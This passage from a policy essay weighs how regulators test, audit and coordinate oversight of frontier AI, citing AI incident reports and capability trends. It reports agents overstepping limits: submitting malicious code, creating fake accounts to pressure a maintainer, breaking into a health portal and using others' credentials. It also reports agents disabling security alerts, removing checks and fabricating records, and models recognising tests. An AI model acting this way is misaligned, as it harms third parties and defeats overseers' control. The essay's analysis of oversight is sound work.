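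These percentages show that an unwelcome tendency became much stronger from one model to the next. They don't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards should block such attacks. A regulator would want to know about such a change before release, but AISI had no power to make OpenAI fix it.

Tests can also be too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, the latter in just over five hours, and AISI said a model had beaten the test the first time it was used (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). Once a model solves the hardest test available, testers know only the minimum it can do. The network also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-guarded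 company.

Rare behaviour is difficult to find because testers may need thousands of runs to see it. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 122 runs, the number AISI used for a single cyber challenge in July, the chance is only about 11%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs, or 15,000 hours of computer time for one task if each run lasts five hours. If customers gave the same agent a million such tasks a day, they would meet the behaviour about 1,000 times a day. The failure rate, run length and number of customer tasks are invented for illustration. A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that rare failures are absent, and testers need a lot of computing time as well as good staff.

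AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, which makes a good test result weaker evidence. OpenAI warns in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) that the resulting error can go in either direction.

Government testing can cause accidents too. In 10 of those 122 runs in July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident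 within about an hour of discovering it, and published a report a week later.

That accident resembles what GPT-6 Astra later did in simulation. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but describes detecting entirely new kinds of failure as an open technical problem. A regulator that never hears about incidents will therefore also be worse at designing tests.

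### Incidents that regulators heard about late

The Commission learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture.

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. But if an agent had used those two months to copy itself or attack a hospital, a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have helped.

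Agents can also interfere with the monitoring that companies rely on. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and switched off security alerts, according to Infobae. A good reporting law would require companies to keep logs that their agents can't alter.

Less is known about China. Over one year, only five of its ten leading developers published safety results with any of their releases, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI reported in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell. Research seems to be growing faster than disclosure, since the number of frontier AI safety papers China produces each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April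 2026.

### Who should check the laboratories?

Self-reporting is the cheapest check, and companies have the best information. OpenAI uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its own models. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. No regulator has comparable access to a company's logs. But the company decides what counts as an incident and how hard to look for one. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises the AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

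Government testers have less reason to be lenient, but they usually see a model shortly before release, so they would not have tested the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A law would have to give testers access to powerful internal models as well.

The White House Accord relies on outside auditors. On 3 December, each signatory agreed to hire one by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This creates a conflict of interest, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else the next year. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

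The regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors and charging companies for them. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go part of the way by having CAISI license and oversee auditors and requiring frontier developers to use one. But Transformer notes that developers wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. A regulator would at least need to receive those recommendations so that it could act on them under another law.

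Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the laboratory addresses a different problem, which is that auditors miss what happens between visits. An auditor who visits in April can't see a message board that agents start in May. An evaluator with continuing, employee-level access could have seen the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June and questioned the decision to carry on. But that person might have agreed with the on-call team, and might come to think like the staff after months of working beside them. The evaluator's independence would depend on who paid them. To be useful, they would also need the power to stop a test, or direct access to someone who had it.

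The next table shows what each check would probably have caught. The judgements assume that competent people carry out the check with the access described and, for self-reporting, that a law covers the incident.

| Check | Hugging Face attack | False tip to Philadelphia police | GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-reporting | Yes, if the June alarm had to be reported | No, until Anthropic noticed two months later | Only if OpenAI ran similar tests |
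| Government testing before release | No, because the main model was never due for release | Perhaps the tendency, but not the tip itself | Yes, AISI found them |
| Paid outside auditor | Perhaps the poor isolation of the test | Perhaps the weak monitoring | Only if the contract included such tests |
| Evaluator inside the laboratory | Probably the June alarm | Only if the evaluator also watched smaller models | Probably, with time to run the tests |

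No single check does well on every criterion. Government testing and embedded evaluators work well together because government testers are independent and embedded evaluators can see what happens between releases. Paid auditors add less unless someone other than the company chooses them. All of them would have had trouble catching the Philadelphia tip, which came from a model few people would have thought to watch. Automatic monitoring of everything an agent does online is more likely to catch such cases than another expert would be.

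### What more money and legal power at home could fix

Funding is the easiest gap to close. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The obstacle is partly procedural. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because House rules prevented its sponsors from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise $100 million.

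CAISI would still be easy to ignore if it only got more money. Congress could write its role into law, give it the right to test models before release and during internal use, and require it to publish what it safely can. The AI Security and Innovation Act already includes the first measure. Congress could do all of this without other countries' agreement, and the United States would gain the most because it has the leading developers.

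The EU already has most of the legal power it needs over models sold in Europe. It would benefit from more technical staff to check companies' answers, and it could ask for incident reports in a standard format, which would make them much easier to count.

In Britain, by contrast, a bigger budget wouldn't have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, though it would let AISI run more tests. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. But that law would have the same gaps as the EU's, because companies could release models late or keep them in-house.

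### Where regulators need other countries

Some incidents cross national borders. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. Australian investigators can examine the portal, but OpenAI, an American company, holds the records of what the agent was trying to do. To get those records, the investigators need help from OpenAI or the American government.

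Governments can learn a lot about foreign open-weight models without international cooperation, since anyone can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. But by the time a government can download a model, criminals can too. To find out how a Chinese model performs in tests before release, or whether a Chinese laboratory has had an accident, other governments depend on the developer or the Chinese government to tell them.

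There is still no standard way to test the safety of agents that act in the real world, as Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, points out in 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Without a shared method, a company can present whichever result looks best, and one government has little reason to accept another's findings. Governments can share some methods without a treaty. In June, AISI began publishing parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use. Test questions are harder to share because developers could train their models on the answers, so governments have to trust one another to keep the questions secret.

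The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has existed since November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. Its main practical work has been joint testing exercises. In one 2025 exercise, several institutes tested AI agents in different languages, mainly to learn how to run such tests, and did not certify any model as safe.

Pairs of countries have gone further. AISI has an agreement with its Australian counterpart to exchange research findings, a joint statement with Germany on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI, and a memorandum with CAISI on sharing research and testing. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is probably the most useful result so far, because it gave both governments the same evidence about a foreign model's hacking ability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that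 in the autumn Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies.

None of these arrangements gives an institute a right to see another country's models, as Britain found in September.

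## Can rules keep up with systems that change within months?

Even a regulator with plenty of staff and full access to the models has to apply rules that lawmakers wrote for earlier ones. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. The last parts of the Act take effect only in 2028.

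The EU can amend the AI Act faster than it made it. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it was signed on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But lawmakers hurried because they wanted to postpone the high-risk rules before those rules applied in August. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Agreeing on new duties would probably take longer than agreeing on a delay.

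### How quickly the models change

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
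2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The "50% time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in the year between the EU's duties taking effect and their enforcement (12/3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10).

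| Interval | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties apply, then become enforceable | 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | 8 months | 2.2-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Gap between quarterly reports | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

Measurements of individual models fit this trend fairly well. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, 15 months later, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, nearly 12 times as long. That growth is slightly slower than the headline rate, but the later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

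*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error of 10% would put yearly growth between eightfold and 13-fold. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

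A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can grade them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks instead at tasks that staff at AI companies gave to their agents. The agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. At OpenAI, that length grew much more slowly than forecasters had expected.

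OpenAI's own figures look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the longer tasks. If the rate drops by about as much when task length doubles again, the agents would have succeeded about 23% of the time in October on tasks of eight to 16 hours. The task length they could manage at that success rate would then have quadrupled in seven months, almost exactly METR's pace.

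A tenfold increase in a year is a reasonable estimate of the growth in what models can sometimes do, but it is too high for what they can do reliably. What models can sometimes do matters more for catastrophic risk, because an attacker can run an agent many times and use the attempt that works.

### How particular rules age

A compute threshold works as long as a model's ability depends mostly on the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict unfamiliar text after their initial training. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they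 answer.

A law can count the later training towards its threshold, as California's does, but not the computation that a customer pays for while using the model. Bengio and colleagues found that this extra computation brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Two users of the same model can therefore get different abilities from it, depending on what they spend.

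Better algorithms undermine thresholds too. Suppose a hypothetical model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times the EU's threshold, and the computation needed to match its abilities falls by a hypothetical two-thirds each year. Two years later, a newcomer could match the model with 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the heavier duties. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, even though the frontier will have moved on. Distillation has a similar effect, because the copier doesn't have to repeat all of the original developer's training.

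A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models cross it, and a small regulator has to spread its attention over all of them.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model don't cover models it is still using internally. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by 5 November, when METR reported on the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and staff who used the strongest internal model guessed that it made them around 12 times as productive.

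The cause is less certain than the acceleration. The productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the change. But nobody disputes that the company was using its strongest models internally before any duty linked to release could apply. If these models help build their successors, a regulator who waits for a release sees each generation only after it has done some of its most important work.

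AI agents fit badly into rules written for chatbots. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable company. Its example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who tested it in the first office would have learned little about how it would behave in the second. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to "high-risk" uses, and a general assistant that can book travel or write code may not fall under any of them. The Code of Practice handles agents better because it requires extensive measures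 against misuse of the underlying model.

### Rules designed to change

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Several kinds of rule are meant to ease this dilemma by making mistakes easier to correct.

The EU wrote broad duties into law and left the details to the Code of Practice, so the AI Office can clarify them faster than a parliament could. On 17 July 2026, the Office told the Code's signatories that they can use data on how people use a model, alongside tests before release, to assess its risks. It also said that in exceptional circumstances companies may use "marginal risk" clauses, which count only the danger a model adds to what is already available. The Office published its account 17 days later, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro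 zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

The drawback is that the EU GPAI Code of Practice is vague. Companies help interpret it because they sit on the task force that discusses what it means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and appeared 15 months after the Code.

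Lawmakers can also let an agency change a threshold. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the compute figure without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This can correct a badly chosen number, but it helps less if compute is the wrong thing to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would reflect more efficient algorithms in initial training, but not changes made to the model afterwards. Developers' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into pieces differently.

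Rules can also impose duties when a model shows a particular ability. Anthropic has set itself such a line, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and make its models harder to steal. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the line. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best estimate for October as a doubling of speed, with a range from 1.3 to three times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the line "has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

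Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion about the cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company called the evidence proprietary and feared it would help competitors. For a legal trigger to work, a regulator would need the right to see that evidence.

Even with the evidence, measurement may be too imprecise. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current rate. If a law had set the trigger at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the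 range was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, which left too few hard tasks to show its limits. METR has since added harder tasks, but it will have to keep doing so. A trigger should probably apply when a model *might* have the ability, unless the developer can show that it doesn't.

That is close to a safety case, in which the developer must present evidence that a system is safe enough. The regulator doesn't need to foresee every new technique, because the developer must explain why its own technique is safe. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The reports that signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office before a release are a mild form of safety case.

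Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, and an official review found that those who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The problem would be worse for AI because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will stay under control. A regulator might have to choose between refusing every advanced model and accepting weak safety cases.

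Licensed private regulators would add speed and expertise. The government would set the required outcome and license several private bodies to write and enforce detailed rules. Each developer would choose its regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that did a poor job. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act are a step towards this model.

But the government may be unable to tell which private regulators are doing a poor job. Suppose that the companies under a lax regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while those under a careful one have a 0.2% chance. After five years, the lax regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record. Meanwhile, its lighter rules would attract companies. The government would need to judge private regulators by their inspections and by smaller incidents, which requires much of the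 expertise it hoped to hire from outside.

Emergency powers are the quickest of these tools. The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. A power to halt releases can address dangers that no rule anticipated, but only if officials learn of them in time. It makes sense as a backstop for other rules, since a government that relied mainly on it would make each decision under pressure and with little evidence.

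### The comparison with aviation and medicines

Statutes can be too slow to keep up with fast-changing technology. In aviation, legislatures address this by leaving most technical detail to agencies. When an accident reveals a fault, the agency can order airlines, within hours if necessary, to fix or ground every aircraft of that type without waiting for new legislation.

Medicines regulators can also be quick. They let manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines each year without another large trial, because they have already approved the way the vaccine is made. In 2020 the United States authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, even though the manufacturer first ran a trial with more than 40,000 people. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's testing and security process once, then check minor updates lightly.

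Medicines regulators, though, usually make the industry wait rather than try to keep pace with it. A company can't sell a drug until it has shown that the drug works and is acceptably safe, however long that takes. The claim that regulators can't keep up with AI assumes that developers will always set the pace, which the law doesn't allow drug companies to do.

Frontier AI differs from drugs, aircraft and vaccines in several ways that make it harder to regulate. AI can harm outsiders during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas an untested drug in a locked laboratory does the public no harm. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, which an aircraft wing cannot do. A frontier model may also be out of date in months, while a new airliner takes years to certify and then flies for decades. Scientists understand how a new flu strain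 changes a vaccine, but a larger training run may produce abilities that nobody predicted.

Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes. Each crash was terrible, but the damage was limited and investigators could study the wreckage. That method works for small AI incidents, which is a good reason to make companies report them, but it can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson.

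Even a mature regime can fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the industry. Boeing employees handled much of the 737 MAX's certification on behalf of the American regulator, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The record of aviation and medicines regulation is evidence against the idea that governments are too slow, but it supports only regimes with expert agencies that can refuse approval. Only the EU has come close to building such a regime for AI.

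### Would coordination speed rules up or slow them down?

The AI Act required coordination between countries, and 27 governments and the European Parliament took more than three years to agree on it. California passed SB 53 in about nine months, although the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. If every change to a rule needed the consent of the United States, China and the EU, the rule would almost certainly become outdated faster than it does now.

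Coordination can save time on technical work. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, and building harder tests takes months. Governments that share tests and accept one another's results avoid repeating that work, and many countries can start using a new test at the same time. A common format for incident reports would also let a regulator in one country spot a pattern from a few cases at home and a few more abroad. None of this requires governments to agree on limits. The EU and more than 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, back an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk. Such a body could revise its methods fairly quickly as long as it only monitored and didn't set binding rules.

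When a regulator needs to stop something, waiting for other countries can be dangerous. After the second 737 MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU's regulator on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. If grounding had required a joint decision, every country would have had to wait for the most reluctant one. Instead, each regulator could act alone on shared information about the crash, and the early groundings put pressure on the United States.

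## Does national regulation lead to international cooperation or get in its way?

Governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX one after another. They all had aviation regulators with the power to do it, and none expected to fall behind a rival by acting first. In AI, the governments that would have to follow the first one to regulate are competing with one another. They have been holding talks since 2023 and have not agreed on any limit.

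### Summits and declarations

Diplomacy on frontier AI began in earnest at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Both the United States and China signed, but the declaration did not commit signatories to any particular action. Later summits in South Korea and France also produced only non-binding pledges, according to UNB. In February 2026, 86 countries, again including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in New Delhi. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that their declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate. It had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but countries can more easily sign a declaration that doesn't require them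 to do anything.

The United Nations created two bodies in 2025, an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies and researchers.

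China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization the same month. It has 29 member countries, none of them major Western democracies, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating it.

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governments that signed it point to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards on their tests. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set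 standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when models reach certain capabilities.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders among the statement's signatories, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list. The signatories therefore govern many AI users but hardly any of the developers they want to control. The statement is also not binding and doesn't specify which capabilities would count.

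*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries issued the statement at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The heads of two American AI companies disagreed with him at the Security Council a day later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared incident reports. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, so the dispute over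 chips may hinder even a modest safety agreement.

### Canada's proposed board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones, to watch for dangers to the financial system and recommend rules. Its recommendations have no legal force until members put them into national law.

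On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the world needed such a body "very quickly", but he didn't say whether other countries had agreed to create it (Global News (2026)). The financial model is attractive for AI because it lets rivals work together without a treaty, but it depends on national regulators who can carry out the recommendations. The United States has many such regulators for banks, but no federal regulator with binding powers over frontier AI.

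### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and their teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The teams were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the official AI dialogue did not meet again for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the gap remarkable, given how quickly AI was developing. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue.

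In late September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which say almost the same thing.

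Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measured estimates of the lead are shorter.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI and draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks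 (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments haven't explained how they would monitor the agreement and still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough.

The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what either should do after an alert. The reports from Shenzhen two days later didn't include those details. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models, but China's public summary did not mention such checks.

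These gaps matter because a government could mistake an accident for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche has warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. After Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, OpenAI took four days to connect it to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network, China's government would have spent those days deciding whether the United States had attacked it. A phone call from Washington would help only if officials there could explain the intrusion.

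### The G20 in Miami

The next chance for progress is the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Leaders including those of China, Canada and Britain are expected to attend, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The American hosts have cut the working groups to four. The innovation group covers AI but focuses on using it to raise productivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The hosts also want to prevent conflicting national rules from holding back business, which is also a kind of international cooperation on AI regulation, but one aimed at reducing regulation.

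The United States has excluded South Africa, whose president signed the September statement, from the Miami summit. The summit is very unlikely to produce a binding agreement on frontier AI. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, and details of the incident channel are more likely to come from that meeting than from the summit's declaration.

### The case for regulating at home first

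Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national law and builds international institutions on top of it. The names refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). There would be four institutions:

1. Domestic regulation. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. They would also meet security standards, report how they use large data centres and let independent testers examine models before release.
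2. An International AI Agency. It would bring the national systems into line, monitor them, and help countries share the benefits of AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.
4. A joint project. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites.

The second and third institutions need the first, because an agency can't certify a regulatory system that doesn't exist. A government with no power over its developers also can't make believable promises about them. This is already a problem for the channel with China. No federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents, and California's law sends reports to a state office. So if a test goes wrong in San Francisco, the White House can warn Beijing only if the company chooses to tell it. A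 federal reporting law would make the American side of the channel much more useful, and Congress could pass one without China's cooperation.

The same is true of stronger promises. The US government has used export controls to force a model off the market, but it has no clear power to cap a training run. If Trump agreed to such a cap at the G20, he would have to rely on the companies to comply voluntarily or ask Congress for a law.

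National rules also give negotiators something to copy. California and New York have already defined a reportable incident and set a deadline for reporting it, two of the things the US-China channel lacks. National rules also provide evidence about how regulation affects industry. American developers have kept releasing new models rapidly since California's law took effect, so a foreign government has little reason to think that publishing safety plans would ruin its own industry. There is no such evidence about limits on training, because nobody has tried them.

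An Oxford group (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) applied similar reasoning to a bill that the British government was then preparing. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, they argue that a well-designed British law could influence foreign companies through a "London Effect" and by setting an example. Under their proposal, Britain would accept credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep emergency powers over foreign systems that could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. Developers of open-weight models would get free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part.

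Britain still has no such law, so nobody knows whether a London Effect exists. Chatham House reports that the government turned to attracting American investment instead, and that many countries that might have copied the EU have moved away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China.

Belfield's plan has fared badly in some ways since 2024. It assumed that frontier regulation was already American policy, but that policy was an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign government would be unwise to base an agreement on rules that a president can quickly revoke alone. The plan also relies on chips as the reward for joining. China has since been turning down Nvidia chips that the United States would let it buy, so the reward is worth less to the country whose participation matters most.

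### The case for waiting

However, a government that regulates first may give away something it could have traded. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B can each adopt a limit on training. A country that adopts the limit loses 6, and the added safety is worth 4 to each country.

| | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Only A adopts it | −2 | 4 |
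| Both adopt it | 2 | 2 |

If A adopts the limit permanently, B gets 4 by doing nothing and only 2 by following, so it does nothing. But if A offers to adopt the limit only if B does, B gets 0 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so it accepts. A therefore does better to wait for B to agree. If each country's limit costs that country c and benefits both countries by b, B follows an unconditional limit only if b is greater than c, but it accepts a conditional offer if 2b is greater than c.

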